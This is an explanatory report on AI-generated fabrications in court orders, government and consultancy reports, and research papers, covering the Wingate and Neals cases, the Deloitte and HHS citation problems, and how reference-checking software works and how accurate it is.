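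The result of Wingate's ruling had indeed stayed the same. But a clerical mistake is normally a slip in recording what the judge decided, such as a wrong date or a sum with two digits swapped. The term is a stretch for four witnesses who were not in the case. Wingate later used the term more broadly, explaining that the mistakes came from a failure to confirm information and had not affected his "core legal reasoning".

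*Did federal judge use AI to write order?* (Vance and Bose, 2025) quotes lawyers who have studied AI errors and did not expect to learn more. Christina Frohock, a law professor at the University of Miami, said that a judge can demand an explanation from a lawyer but not the other way round. She thought the public would probably never find out what had happened "unless an appellate court demands it". Ben Cooper of the University of Mississippi called realistic but false details the "hallmark" of AI use in a judge's office, though he could not prove AI had been used and doubted that anyone could.

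### What the judges disclosed

Grassley, an Iowa Republican, eventually obtained the explanation as chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, which oversees the federal courts. Grassley (2025) wrote to Wingate on 6 October, setting out the errors, and sent a similar inquiry to Neals. He asked both judges whether they or their staff had used generative AI, and whether anyone had entered non-public case information into it. He argued that judges should meet a higher standard than lawyers because their rulings bind people.

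An anonymous source had already told reporters that a temporary assistant had used AI on the CorMedix opinion. Neals (2025) confirmed this on 20 October in a letter to Robert Conrad, the director of the federal courts' administrative office. The assistant was a law school intern who had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. Neals had told his staff not to use generative AI for research or drafting, but until then he had not put the ban in writing. The intern's law school also prohibited such use.

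Wingate (2025) wrote to Conrad the next day that a law clerk (a lawyer who helps a judge with research and drafting) had used the AI search tool Perplexity as "a foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the docket. The errors in the order fit that use. The clerk wanted a summary of the case and the draft contained made-up parties and evidence, much as the AI tool used at Berlingske produced nonexistent experts when a journalist wanted an article summarized. Wingate did not say what the clerk typed or which documents Perplexity could open, so the exact cause is unknown.

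Both judges said that every draft normally goes through several levels of review, including citation-checking software whose results staff verify, but that in each case an early draft had reached the docket before that review. The two letters describe the review and the mistake in almost the same words, including the sentence "It was a draft that should have never been docketed." The judges or their advisers may have worked from a common text, so the letters are less useful as independent accounts of what went wrong.

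Neither judge explained how an unfinished draft came to be filed, or whether he had read it first. A judge's signature on an order is supposed to mean that he has adopted it, just as Peter LoDuca's signature made him answerable for the *Mata* filing. The skipped review also can't explain why *Cousins* was still in Wingate's corrected order, since his office had a second chance to check the order when it prepared that version. His October letter did not mention *Cousins*, although Mississippi Today had questioned the citation 12 weeks earlier.

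The two judges adopted different safeguards. Neals put his ban in writing for clerks and interns and said he had strengthened his review process, without giving details. He distinguished using generative AI to write content from using research tools with built-in AI, which he considered unavoidable. His ban is meant to last until the federal courts, which had only interim AI guidance at the time, adopt permanent rules. A written ban is easier to enforce than a spoken one, but this intern broke the law school's policy as well as the judge's, so a written ban alone probably wouldn't have prevented the error.

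Wingate did not ban AI in his announcement, but he now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before he receives it. Staff must also print each cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it to the final draft. The printing rule is a good check for invented cases such as *Cousins*, because they are not in Westlaw to print. It would not have caught the 11 false plaintiffs or the four missing witnesses. The second clerk would have to catch those by comparing the draft with the documents in the case. The printing rule also works only if the draft goes through the process, which did not happen in July.

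### Removing a flawed order or leaving it visible

Wingate and Neals both said they took the flawed text off the docket so that nobody would rely on it. Wingate thought that leaving it there would be confusing, and he worried that people, including those without lawyers, might cite it in future cases. Lawyers use judges' opinions as precedents, so someone who found the original CorMedix opinion could have copied its false quotations in good faith. A person without a lawyer might not notice a warning label.

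The state's main argument for keeping Wingate's original order was that it expected the case to reach the Fifth Circuit, where the judges would need a complete record of every order. Grassley urged both judges to restore their original orders so that the public could see what the courts had done.

A court could meet both concerns by leaving the original on the docket, clearly labeled as superseded and linked to the new version, as scientific journals do with retracted papers. The label can also help someone who already has a copy and returns to check the docket. Wingate pointed out that no policy required him to mark a corrected opinion as substantively altered. The lack of a policy may excuse him, but it also leaves the next judge in his position free to do the same.

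Wingate's original order remained public only because the state had attached a copy to a later motion. The Fifth Circuit judges wrote in a footnote that they were "grateful, and, indeed, lucky" to have that copy. Wingate mentioned it in his letter and said the clerk's office would keep another under its record-keeping rules. Because the public could still read the order as an exhibit, removing the original from the docket did little to stop people from citing it, and mainly removed the place where readers would have expected to find a warning.

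Neals did more to correct the record in one respect. He wrote in a footnote to his final opinion that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion" on 30 June and withdrawn it. The footnote doesn't mention false quotations or ChatGPT, so a lawyer who had relied on the June version would learn that it was a draft, but not that it misstated how other judges had ruled. Neals also wrote that the clerk's office keeps a copy of the original but will not use it for any other purpose.

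### The Fifth Circuit's ruling

In August 2025, Wingate replaced the restraining order with a preliminary injunction, finding that House Bill 1193 conflicted with the First Amendment (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi, *Order*, 2025). The state appealed, which gave the Fifth Circuit a chance to consider how Wingate had handled the case.

On 21 August 2026, the appeals court's clerk told both sides to be ready to argue whether the case should go to a new judge, according to Vance and Bose (2026) in *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*. At the hearing ten days later, Judge Jerry Smith asked whether the court could be confident that the invented names and statements "didn't infect [Judge Wingate's] ultimate reasoning", as Legal Tech Monitor (2026) reports. Rob McDuff, the plaintiffs' lawyer, agreed that the matter was serious but said "it's not as if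 AI told Judge Wingate to grant" the restraining order.

McDuff may well be right, since nobody has produced evidence that Perplexity influenced the result. Wingate also held a hearing before he granted the injunction. But an appeals court judges a ruling largely by its written reasons. If those reasons include evidence that nobody submitted, the appeals judges cannot reliably tell what the trial judge would have decided without it.

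On 22 October 2026 the court vacated the injunction and told the chief judge of Wingate's district to give the case to another judge. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* that Smith, joined by Judge Kurt Engelhardt, wrote of "extraordinarily grave errors". They listed the false parties, facts and quotations in the first order and the nonexistent case in the corrected one. They also criticized Wingate for backdating the corrected order and refusing to restore the original, and found that he had misread Supreme Court precedents.

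Moving a case to another judge is rare, and the Fifth Circuit has two tests for it. Under the first, the court considers whether the original judge would find it hard to set aside views that the appeals court has rejected, whether a change would preserve the appearance of justice, and whether it would waste too much work. Under the second, the court considers whether an outside observer could reasonably doubt the judge's impartiality. Arrington reports that the court found both tests satisfied.

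The ruling does not establish that AI errors alone are enough to overturn an order, because the injunction it cancelled was a later document than the restraining order with the invented parties, and the court also had legal objections to the injunction. *Shahid* comes closer to establishing this, because the Georgia order itself relied on the fake cases. Smith's opinion also suggested that the trial court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had manipulated the law, apparently to serve a policy agenda. Wingate had admitted to AI use only in the draft of the July order. The third judge, Catharina Haynes, joined only the final paragraph, which contains the outcome, so two of the three judges supported the harshest criticism.

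The court imposed no sanction on Wingate. Eight months earlier, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit had fined a lawyer $2,500 over an unchecked AI brief. The difference is partly because complaints about a federal judge's conduct normally go through a separate disciplinary process. Still, a lawyer who files invented material can expect a judge to demand an explanation within weeks. The state asked Wingate for an explanation in July 2025, and he disclosed the use of AI in October, after a senator intervened.

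The ruling did not decide whether House Bill 1193 is constitutional, though Smith spent ten pages of his opinion telling the next judge how to interpret the law. The blocked parts of the law can now take effect (Bates, 2026, *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal*). The teachers, parents and students who brought the case can ask the full Fifth Circuit to rehear the appeal. Otherwise, they must continue the case before a new judge, without the injunction.

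## Government and consultancy reports with invented sources

The state's lawyers read Judge Wingate's order closely because they had just lost. A government report may recommend how to spend money or reorganize a public service, but it usually has no opposing side to look up its footnotes. Departments often hire consultants because they lack staff with the right expertise, so the department that ordered the report may not be able to check it either.

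A reader who can't find a study cited in a government report can write to the department or request documents under a freedom-of-information law, but neither step obliges an official to explain how the study got into the report. In *Mata*, by contrast, Judge Castel could order the lawyers to hand over the cases they had cited. A judge can demand an explanation for a government report only if somebody sues, and that usually takes a plaintiff whom the report has harmed.

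### Deloitte in Australia and Canada

In July 2025 the Australian government published a 237-page report on its enforcement of welfare rules. The consulting firm Deloitte had charged about $290,000 for it. Paoli (2025) writes in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* that a researcher noticed references to academic papers that do not exist and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. The quotation is more worrying, because officials who enforce welfare rules need to know what the courts have said about those rules.

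A revised version then appeared on the government's website with little publicity. In it, Deloitte disclosed that it had used Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service that gives businesses access to OpenAI's models, and wrote that the changes "in no way impact or affect" the report's findings and recommendations. Anyone who opened the new file could read about the changes, but people who had saved the July version would have learned of them only from the press or by going back to the website.

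Deloitte's Australian firm had to refund part of its fee. The government could get money back because it was a paying client, but few readers of a false document are in that position. The refund did not compensate anyone else who had relied on the first version.

A second Deloitte report with false references had already been public for five months when the Australian errors made the news in October. The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador had commissioned it to deal with a shortage of nurses and doctors. The 526-page report covered virtual care, incentives to keep staff and the effects of the pandemic on health workers. The province paid just under $1.6 million for it in eight instalments, a figure obtained through an access-to-information request and published on a blog on 19 November 2025.

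Three days later the Independent, a news outlet that covers the province, published an investigation of the references. According to Paoli, it found papers that did not exist, real researchers credited with work they had not done, and supposed co-authors who said they had never worked together. One paper was supposedly published in the *Canadian Journal of Respiratory Therapy*, but a search of the journal's database did not find it.

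Gail Tomblin Murphy, an adjunct professor of nursing at Dalhousie University in Nova Scotia, was one of the researchers named. She told the Independent that the paper credited to her "does not exist" and that she had worked with only three of its six other supposed authors. Like Scott Shambaugh with his blog, she could recognize the error from memory. Nobody appears to have asked her before the report came out, and researchers aren't normally told when a government document cites them.

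Deloitte Canada told Fortune that it "firmly stands behind" the recommendations in its report. It was making "a small number of citation corrections", which it said did not affect the findings. It also said that AI had not written the report, but that staff had selectively used AI "to support a small number of research citations".

That last phrase is vague, but it may describe how the errors arose. If staff wrote a statement first and then asked an AI tool for a source to support it, they made the kind of request that leads language models to invent citations. Working this way also reverses the usual order of research, in which a person reads a study before deciding what to write.

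The uncorrected report was still on the government's website two days after the Independent's story. The Liberal government that ordered the report was out of office, and Tony Wakeham, a Progressive Conservative, had become premier in late October. Neither the premier's office nor the health department immediately answered Fortune's questions, and there was no public information about a refund.

### Reports that nobody can send back

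The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) released its "Make America Healthy Again" report on the nation's health in May 2025. According to Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026), the report cited studies that nobody could find and misstated the results of others. Techdirt, a technology blog openly hostile to Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., describes the role of AI as "wide speculation", so AI use is only suspected in this case.

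Techdirt sees a pattern at the department. It also points to a report that Kennedy sent to Congress in June 2025 to support changes to COVID vaccine recommendations. The report relied on unpublished studies and on others that did not support what HHS wrote about them. That may well show poor use of evidence, but it is weak evidence of AI use, because people misread studies or read them selectively without AI. Citations to studies that do not exist are harder to explain that way.

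Other government bodies have had the same problem as HHS. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) covers five cases of AI hallucinations that embarrassed governments, including one in South Africa, which released a draft AI policy in 2026. Draft policies have an advantage over finished reports because governments commonly ask the public to comment on drafts. This gives readers a reason to check the references while officials can still withdraw or rewrite the text, before anyone has to follow it.

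Consulting firms also publish papers that no client ordered. In October 2025 KPMG, one of the world's largest accounting and consulting firms, published a paper on the benefits of AI. In June 2026 an investigation of the paper's 45 citations found that it was full of AI hallucinations, according to Moon (2026) in *A report on the benefits of AI*. KPMG then withdrew the paper.

The paper had been public for about eight months. No client could ask for a refund, and readers who had repeated its claims had no contract with KPMG to enforce. But KPMG sells advice on the same subject, so it had a reputation to protect. It could also act alone because it owned the paper. Deloitte's reports belonged to governments that might already have used them to make decisions, so taking them offline would not have been enough.

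### Seven citations in a funding notice

In 2026 a set of doubtful citations from HHS did come before a judge. The Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program, which Congress set up in 2010, gives grants to organizations that work with teenagers. On 23 June HHS published two funding notices with new conditions for applicants. Three days later it ended nearly all the grants from the 2023 round, most of them in the third year of five. About 50 organizations lost their funding, according to NPR's *Congress passed $100 million for teen pregnancy prevention* (2026).

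The notices required grantees to teach "body literacy", defined as "the ability to understand how the body functions in a state of health". HHS cited journal articles for its claim that girls who learn it are much more likely to remain abstinent than their "body-illiterate peers".

Two counties, Hennepin in Minnesota and King in Washington state, sued HHS on 14 July together with Planned Parenthood of the Heartland and SIECUS, a sex education organization. Kate Talmor, one of their lawyers, had looked up the seven articles cited in the notices. The plaintiffs' brief, posted by Public Citizen (2026), a campaign group whose lawyers worked on the case, sets out what she found:

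| Articles | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Two | No such article exists |
| Three | The named author published nothing in the named journal, but did publish an article with a similar title in a different one |
| Two | The plaintiffs did not challenge them |

The three similar articles did not support the claims in the notices. HHS had cited one of them on "adolescent sexual decision-making", but the real article is about rates of sexually transmitted infection among adults with several partners. Another reviews family planning methods based on tracking fertility and does not support the claim that body literacy keeps girls abstinent. Talmor could show that the references were wrong by searching the journals, but to show that correcting them would not have helped, she had to read the articles HHS might have meant.

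Talmor was working for one side, so her count deserves the same caution as any advocate's evidence. But anyone with access to a library can repeat it, and HHS had a strong reason to point out any mistake. HHS filed its response on 24 July. Five days later, Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs’ Reply in Support of Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay* (2026) said that HHS had not defended the citations. HHS had argued instead that the emergency schedule left no time for a full discussion, and that a comprehensive review would show it had acted reasonably.

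The first public account of the seven bad HHS citations came about three weeks after the notices, compared with six months for the Canadian report. This was probably because the organizations had just lost their grants and their lawyers were looking for weaknesses in the documents that had replaced them, rather than because the errors were easier to find. Without that scrutiny, the citations might still be in place.

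### What the judge wrote about AI

Judge Christopher Cooper of the federal district court in Washington, DC, ruled on 19 August. On page 46 of his 61-page opinion, he wrote that the notices "(remarkably)" cited research papers that "appear either not to exist or not to support the propositions" attached to them. He called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) quotes the opinion at length.

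Cooper wrote that the studies "appear" not to exist and referred to a hallmark of AI use, but he stopped short of finding that anyone at HHS had used AI. The plaintiffs had not claimed to have proof either. They argued in their brief that with five bad citations out of seven, it was "reasonable to infer" that AI had helped to draft the notices. That inference is fair, given that two of the articles do not exist.

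Some coverage went further than the judge did. Crosscheck wrote in its summary that he "found" HHS had built its policy on citations that do not exist, and Techdirt reported in its headline that the court told HHS to stop using AI. The judge's one-page *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) mentions neither AI nor citations.

The ruling was also preliminary. To get an injunction before a full hearing, the plaintiffs had to show, among other things, that they were likely to win and that they faced harm that could not be undone. Cooper concluded that the new policy was "likely arbitrary and capricious", a legal term for a government decision made without adequate reasons.

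The citations were a small part of those reasons. Cooper accepted that HHS was "perfectly entitled to formulate its own views" about teen pregnancy, but objected that it was imposing conditions that Congress had not intended, or that were unreasonable or unexplained. In the passage NPR quotes, he listed the abstinence-only approach, the "nebulous concept of 'body literacy'" and a ban on the "normalization" of sexual activity among minors. The policy might well have failed even if all seven references had been correct, so the case is poor evidence that invented citations alone can bring down a government policy.

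### What a court can order

A newspaper that found the same five bad citations could have published them, asked HHS for comment and printed any reply. Cooper could do more because the Administrative Procedure Act lets a federal court set aside an agency's action if the agency acted unlawfully or arbitrarily. An agency has to show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. A study that does not exist can't be part of that connection, so a false footnote can weaken the agency's legal position as well as embarrass it.

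Cooper ordered HHS, its employees and anyone acting with them to stop implementing the policy until he makes a final ruling. HHS also had to file a written response on a timetable he had set, but he did not require it to explain the citations, and it did not do so. In *Mata* the judge wanted to know how the fake cases had got into the filing because he was deciding whether to punish the lawyers who signed it. Cooper was deciding whether a policy was lawful, and for that it was enough to know that the evidence was bad. He did not order HHS to correct the notices or disclose who had drafted them.

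He also did not restore the plaintiffs' cancelled grants, which were worth about $67 million according to Common Dreams. K-12 Dive reports that he left them cancelled because of questions over the court's jurisdiction. Under the Tucker Act, many disputes over government contracts belong in a separate court, the Court of Federal Claims. HHS argued that the grants were such contracts. The plaintiffs replied that they were not, and that in any case they were challenging the policy, not the loss of particular grants.

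The plaintiffs had therefore stopped the policy without recovering their money. By late September, with less than a week left in the financial year, HHS had spent only about $500,000 of the $101 million Congress had set aside for the program, NPR reported. Ninety-two members of Congress signed a letter urging it to spend the rest. The plaintiffs had already asked the court to hold the funds, according to Georgetown Law's list of filings. In October, Hennepin County alleged that HHS had since illegally awarded program funds to a contractor with links to President Trump. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Minn. county alleges federal administration illegally awarded teen pregnancy prevention funds* that the county's lawyers said the award was made out of public view and with unusual haste.

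Meanwhile, the organizations suffered most of the harm. Planned Parenthood of the Heartland had laid off ten people by 20 July. Bridgercare, a Montana non-profit whose education program covered 21 counties, told NPR it would have to lay off staff too. King County had spent three years testing a program for young men in the legal and child welfare systems, and said most of this work would be wasted if it could not finish the study. HHS caused these losses by ending the grants, and they would have happened even if every footnote had been correct.

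Most readers of a flawed government document could not have brought this case, since someone who had only looked up the footnotes would have had a much weaker claim than these plaintiffs. HHS argued that even the plaintiffs had no right to challenge the notices, because most of them had not applied for the new grants. The plaintiffs answered that the new conditions shut them out of a program in which they were ready to compete.

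The type of document also matters, because the Administrative Procedure Act covers "final agency action", which means a settled decision that determines somebody's rights or obligations or has legal consequences. The plaintiffs argued that the funding notices qualified because an organization had to meet the conditions in them to get a grant. A report on the nation's health doesn't require anyone to do anything, so someone who could prove that every source in the "Make America Healthy Again" report was fake would probably have had to wait until HHS used the report to justify a rule or funding decision, and then challenge that.

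### When the conclusions can survive

Deloitte said in both countries that some references were wrong but the findings were not affected. This can be true. If a report cites four sources for a statement and one is invented, the other three still support it. It may also cite a nonexistent paper for a fact that any textbook would confirm. A reader can test the defence by removing the invented source and checking what evidence remains for the statement it supported.

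The clearest case of a conclusion holding up despite invented sources comes from a court. Kathryn Williams said her briefs in *Withers* stated the law correctly even though they cited fake cases. Judge Aycock gave her no credit for that. The same reasoning applies to consultants, because a government that pays for a long report is paying for evidence as well as advice.

The conclusions of Deloitte's Australian report may hold up without its invented sources. Legal conclusions often rest on more than one judgment, so a report can lose an invented quotation and still describe the law accurately. But the assurance that nothing important had changed came from Deloitte, which had written the findings and was repaying part of its fee. The defence would be stronger if it listed each invented source beside the sentence it supported and the evidence that remains, so that other people could check it.

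A conclusion calculated from an invented source is much harder to defend. The Independent found that the Canadian report had based conclusions about cost-effectiveness on made-up papers. A cost-effectiveness analysis compares what a measure costs with what it achieves, and the estimate of what it achieves often comes from published research. Suppose a province is considering a $10,000 bonus for nurses who stay. If research shows that the bonus prevents one resignation for every five nurses who receive it, each resignation prevented costs $50,000. If it prevents one for every 20, the cost is $200,000. The province might accept the first cost but not the second. If the study behind the estimate does not exist, the province has no basis for choosing between the two figures.

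Deloitte could still be right that its Canadian findings hold, if real studies give similar figures. It could then easily name those studies and show the calculation again. Deloitte did neither when it said, while still revising the report, that it stood behind its recommendations.

The defence is weakest for the teen pregnancy notices, because the law required evidence. According to Crosscheck, Congress divided the program's money into two tiers. Three-quarters goes to Tier 1, for "replicating programs that have been proven effective through rigorous evaluation", and the rest to Tier 2, for developing and testing new approaches. HHS made body literacy a requirement in both, yet its notice referred to a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide". Cooper noted that HHS would previously have struggled to fund such an approach under Tier 1. Without the studies, the notices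 gave very little evidence linking body literacy to a lower risk of teen pregnancy.

Crosscheck argues that the false citations appeared exactly where the law required evidence and none was available. This is persuasive for Tier 1 but less so for Tier 2, since an approach does not need to be proven before it is tested. HHS would still have had to explain why it was requiring this one.

The argument also suggests a more general reason to distrust the defence. If no studies show that body literacy keeps girls abstinent, a librarian asked for them will find none, but a language model may invent some. Invented sources are therefore more likely to appear where real evidence is thin, which is where a conclusion is least likely to have other support.

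Correcting a footnote does not necessarily solve this problem. An author who needs to replace an invented paper can search for a real one that agrees with the sentence already in the report, and will often find one. The new reference will pass any check of whether the paper exists and supports the claim. But the author will have looked only for research that agrees with the conclusion, and a reader of the revised report can't tell whether other studies contradict it.

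## Software that checks references, and what it found in research papers

Kate Talmor had seven articles to look up when she checked the teen pregnancy notices. A paper at a computational linguistics conference typically cites about 40 sources, and the largest conferences publish thousands of papers a year, so nobody could check all the references by hand. Since late 2025, researchers and at least one company have used software to check the references in whole conferences and archives.

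Charlotin's database of court decisions contains only the fakes that somebody noticed, while these audits also cover papers that no reader doubted. But the software they use can mistake a real source for an invented one, and in one audit this happened so often that the author withdrew the result.

### How a reference checker works

The program first has to find the list of references. This is easy in an author's source file, where every reference is a separate entry. But many checkers work from PDFs, which usually store the position of characters on a page without marking where one reference ends and the next begins. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found that GROBID, an extraction program, sometimes recovered only about 10 references from a paper with 50 when the list ran over several pages. A program can also lose the spaces between words or read a row of a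 table as a reference.

Next, the program splits each entry into authors, title, publication, year and any identifier, such as a DOI or the number that arXiv gives each paper. (arXiv is a preprint server, a site where researchers post papers before or without peer review.) Journals arrange these parts in many ways, so the program may put half the title in the author field and then search for a title that doesn't exist. If a missing space joins a DOI to the next word, the program looks up a code that nobody registered.

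The checker then looks up the identifier and searches for the title in databases such as Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. All of them are incomplete, and they often lack theses, technical reports and workshop papers. A database may also refuse automated requests, and a badly designed checker counts the unanswered query as a missing work. A checker can also make the opposite error and accept an invented citation because the fake work has a database entry. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a growing number of Google Scholar entries for works that exist only in other papers' reference lists.

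The program scores how closely each search result matches the citation. A common method counts the single-character changes needed to turn one title into the other, divides by the length of the longer title and subtracts the result from 1. "Deep leaning" needs one more letter to become "Deep learning", which has 13 characters, so the score is 1 − 1/13, or about 0.92. Sakai and colleagues accepted scores of 0.9 or higher. A stricter threshold flags more typing errors, and a looser one accepts titles that merely resemble a real one. Better checkers also compare the names, year and publication, because a citation can attach invented authors to a real title.

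A person then has to search publishers' sites for each doubtful entry and decide whether it is invented or a garbled version of a real reference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, found that many references that first looked suspicious were acceptable variants, probable human errors or mismatches in the publisher's records.

An AI detector doesn't check references, so it can't distinguish a real citation from a fake one, as Badalova and Mayr (2026) point out in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*. A paper written entirely by AI will pass a reference checker if its sources are real, while a careless human's paper can fail. A detector's top score is also easy to misread. The organizers of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, explain that a score of 100% from Pangram means that every word falls in a stretch of text that Pangram flagged as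 containing AI writing, not that AI wrote every word.

### A rate that fell from 17% to 0.14%

In January 2026, H. Kemal İlter of Bakırçay University in Turkey reported finding no trace of 17.0% of the works cited in 50 surveys of research on language models. A reader, Rafał Wrona, asked how that figure fitted the paper's own breakdown of errors. The question led İlter to re-examine the program used to check the references, and most of the apparently invented references turned out to be the program's errors. İlter withdrew the 17.0% figure that November in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors* (2026).

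The program had read the surveys as PDFs. It extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 and classified 939 citations from the other 34 as "phantoms". İlter compared these with the authors' source files:

| What the 939 "phantoms" were | Number |
|---|---|
| Real works that the new check confirmed | 652 |
| Real works with a wrong identifier, web pages and similar items, or entries the new check could not settle | 42 |
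| Entries that needed checking by hand, none of them invented | 37 |
| Text that matched no reference, probably pieces of tables, captions and broken lines | 208 |

Many of the program's mistakes were trivial. In 116 cases it had read the text after a DOI as part of the DOI, and in 33 it had cut an identifier short. Both errors produce a code that leads nowhere, just as an invented DOI does.

For the new audit, İlter took the references directly from the source files and got 9,012 scholarly references that could be checked. Software confirmed most of them, and İlter reviewed 326 entries by hand. Of the 9,012 references, 13 were invented, or 0.14% (95% confidence interval 0.08% to 0.25%). The original figure was more than 100 times too high, but the original program had not flagged any of the 13. Nine of them were in papers from which it had extracted no citations.

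Nine of the 13 were what İlter calls chimeric references, which combine details of real publications into one that does not exist. One gave the correct arXiv number for a well-known paper called "Self-Refine" but added "with GPT-4" to the title and listed invented authors. Anyone who followed the number would have found a real paper on the right subject. Comparing authors caught only two of the nine, mostly because the software could not find the real papers under the altered titles.

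Nobody else checked İlter's verdicts. An AI assistant, Claude, helped to prepare them, and 280 of the 326 did not involve an individual search. The 50 papers come from one field and a period of less than five months. These are good reasons not to apply the 0.14% figure to research in general, but they do not justify restoring the 17.0% figure. İlter's correction is unusually informative because it lists each withdrawn claim and the cause of each error, whereas Judge Wingate's replacement order did not tell readers what had changed.

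### Why a small error rate flags many sound papers

Badalova and Mayr tested five reference checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found problems with 33, including wrong DOIs and works they could not verify.

| Checker | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
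| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problem but flagged about half of the valid references. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed nearly half of the problems. One document contained 26 of the 33 problems, so the test is too small to rank the tools reliably.

A much more accurate checker would still flag many honest authors, because it has dozens of chances to make a mistake in each paper. The numbers in the following example are hypothetical.

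Suppose a checker wrongly flags 1% of sound references, and a paper has 50 references, all sound. Each reference has a 99% chance of passing, so if the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 pass is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60.5%. The checker would therefore wrongly flag at least one reference in about 39.5% of such papers.

Now suppose a conference receives 10,000 papers, of which 1% contain an invented citation, and the checker catches 95% of those.

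- Affected papers flagged: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- Sound papers flagged: 9,900 × 0.395 = about 3,910
- Share of flagged papers that are affected: 95 ÷ (95 + 3,910) = about 2.4%

A conference that rejected every flagged paper would lose about 41 sound papers for each affected one. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.1% per reference would lower that to about five.

This is why a person has to look at each flag before anyone accuses an author. The software is still worth having. In the example of 10,000 papers, it reduces the number of references that people need to examine from 500,000 to about 5,000.

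Sakai and colleagues got better results than this from a real search, but most of their flags were also false. Their program flagged 2,950 of 17,842 papers. When they checked these by hand, they found an invented citation in 295, or one in ten. Papers with more flags were more likely to be affected. Only 5% of papers with a single flag contained an invented citation, compared with 41% of those with three flags and all ten papers with nine or more. A conference could therefore check the papers with the most flags first, but it would still need to check the others, because about two-thirds of the affected papers had only one or two flags.

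### Four large audits

Most of the evidence on research papers comes from four audits. Sakai and colleagues searched papers from the ACL, NAACL and EMNLP conferences, which publish research on computers and human language. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, reports a search by GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells an AI detector and a reference checker. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and four colleagues audited biomedical papers and published the results in The Lancet in May 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes their audit. Zhao and colleagues covered the widest range of subjects.

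| Audit | What it searched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 papers with 741,656 citations, 2024 and 2025 | 20 affected papers in 2024 and 275 in 2025 |
| Shmatko and colleagues (GPTZero) | 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025 | 100 invented citations in 53 papers |
| Topaz and colleagues | About 2.5 million biomedical papers, January 2023 to February 2026, with 97.1 million checked references | 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers |
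| Zhao and colleagues | About 2.5 million papers with 111 million references, 2020 to 2025 | An estimated 146,932 invented references in 2025 |

In Sakai and colleagues' audit, the share of papers with at least one invented citation rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025, and reached 3.7% at EMNLP, the last of the 2025 conferences. These figures are minimums. The program examined only citations that mentioned arXiv or the field's own conferences, and the researchers stopped checking a paper once they had found one fake. They counted a citation as invented if it resembled a real paper but got at least two main details wrong, so the total may include a few badly garbled references to real papers.

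GPTZero has a commercial interest in the NeurIPS result. The page that reports it also advertises the company's checker as "the only tool of its kind", although Badalova and Mayr found five others. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* also notes the promotion. GPTZero had earlier found more than 50 invented citations in papers submitted to another AI conference, ICLR. Goldman (2026) reports in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that ICLR then hired the company to check later submissions. GPTZero has also checked Deloitte's Australian report and calculated how much money its product would have saved the firm.

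The 100 citations are still false. GPTZero's staff reviewed every flag, and the company published each citation with a note on what was wrong, so anyone can check them. Some are obviously false, such as one credited to "Firstname Lastname and Others". In one case, the authors replied that they had made a mistake in generating the reference and named the real paper they had meant to cite.

The company's accuracy claims are harder to assess. It says its checker catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations but has a higher false-positive rate, and it gives no number for that rate. A conference would need that number to decide whether to buy the product.

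*Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) cites a much higher estimate by Mark Russinovich and colleagues, who found at least two probably invented references in about one in 20 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS and USENIX Security conferences. Russinovich also created RefChecker, the tool that flagged half of the sound references in Badalova and Mayr's test, so false positives may explain some of the gap. GPTZero also reported finding hundreds of invented citations at NeurIPS but published only 100, so its total is incomplete.

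### Why the biomedical totals disagree

Topaz's team started with references that had a DOI or a PubMed number, which identifies a paper in the main index of medical research. The software retrieved the record for that number and compared it with the citation. If they didn't match, it searched for the title in four databases, and the team counted a reference as invented only if none of them had it. The share of papers with invented references rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025, and reached one in 277 by early 2026.

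According to CIDRAP, 91% of the references that the system classified as invented really were. If that rate holds for all 4,046, about 360 are false positives. Practical Neurology reports that the team did not estimate how many fakes the system missed. The number could be large, because the audit left out nearly a quarter of the references, which had no identifier. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) thinks the most blatant fakes are among the excluded references. This reader searched reference lists for works credited to both "J. Doe" and "J. Smith" and reports finding more than 300 suspicious articles.

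Zhao and colleagues checked references in papers from arXiv, two other preprint collections (bioRxiv and SSRN) and a sample of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They counted the references whose titles they could not match to any known work. Before ChatGPT, a fairly steady share had gone unmatched because of misread titles and gaps in the databases. The researchers subtracted this share from the later figures and treated the rest as invented, without trying to decide whether any particular reference was. By August 2025 this excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central.

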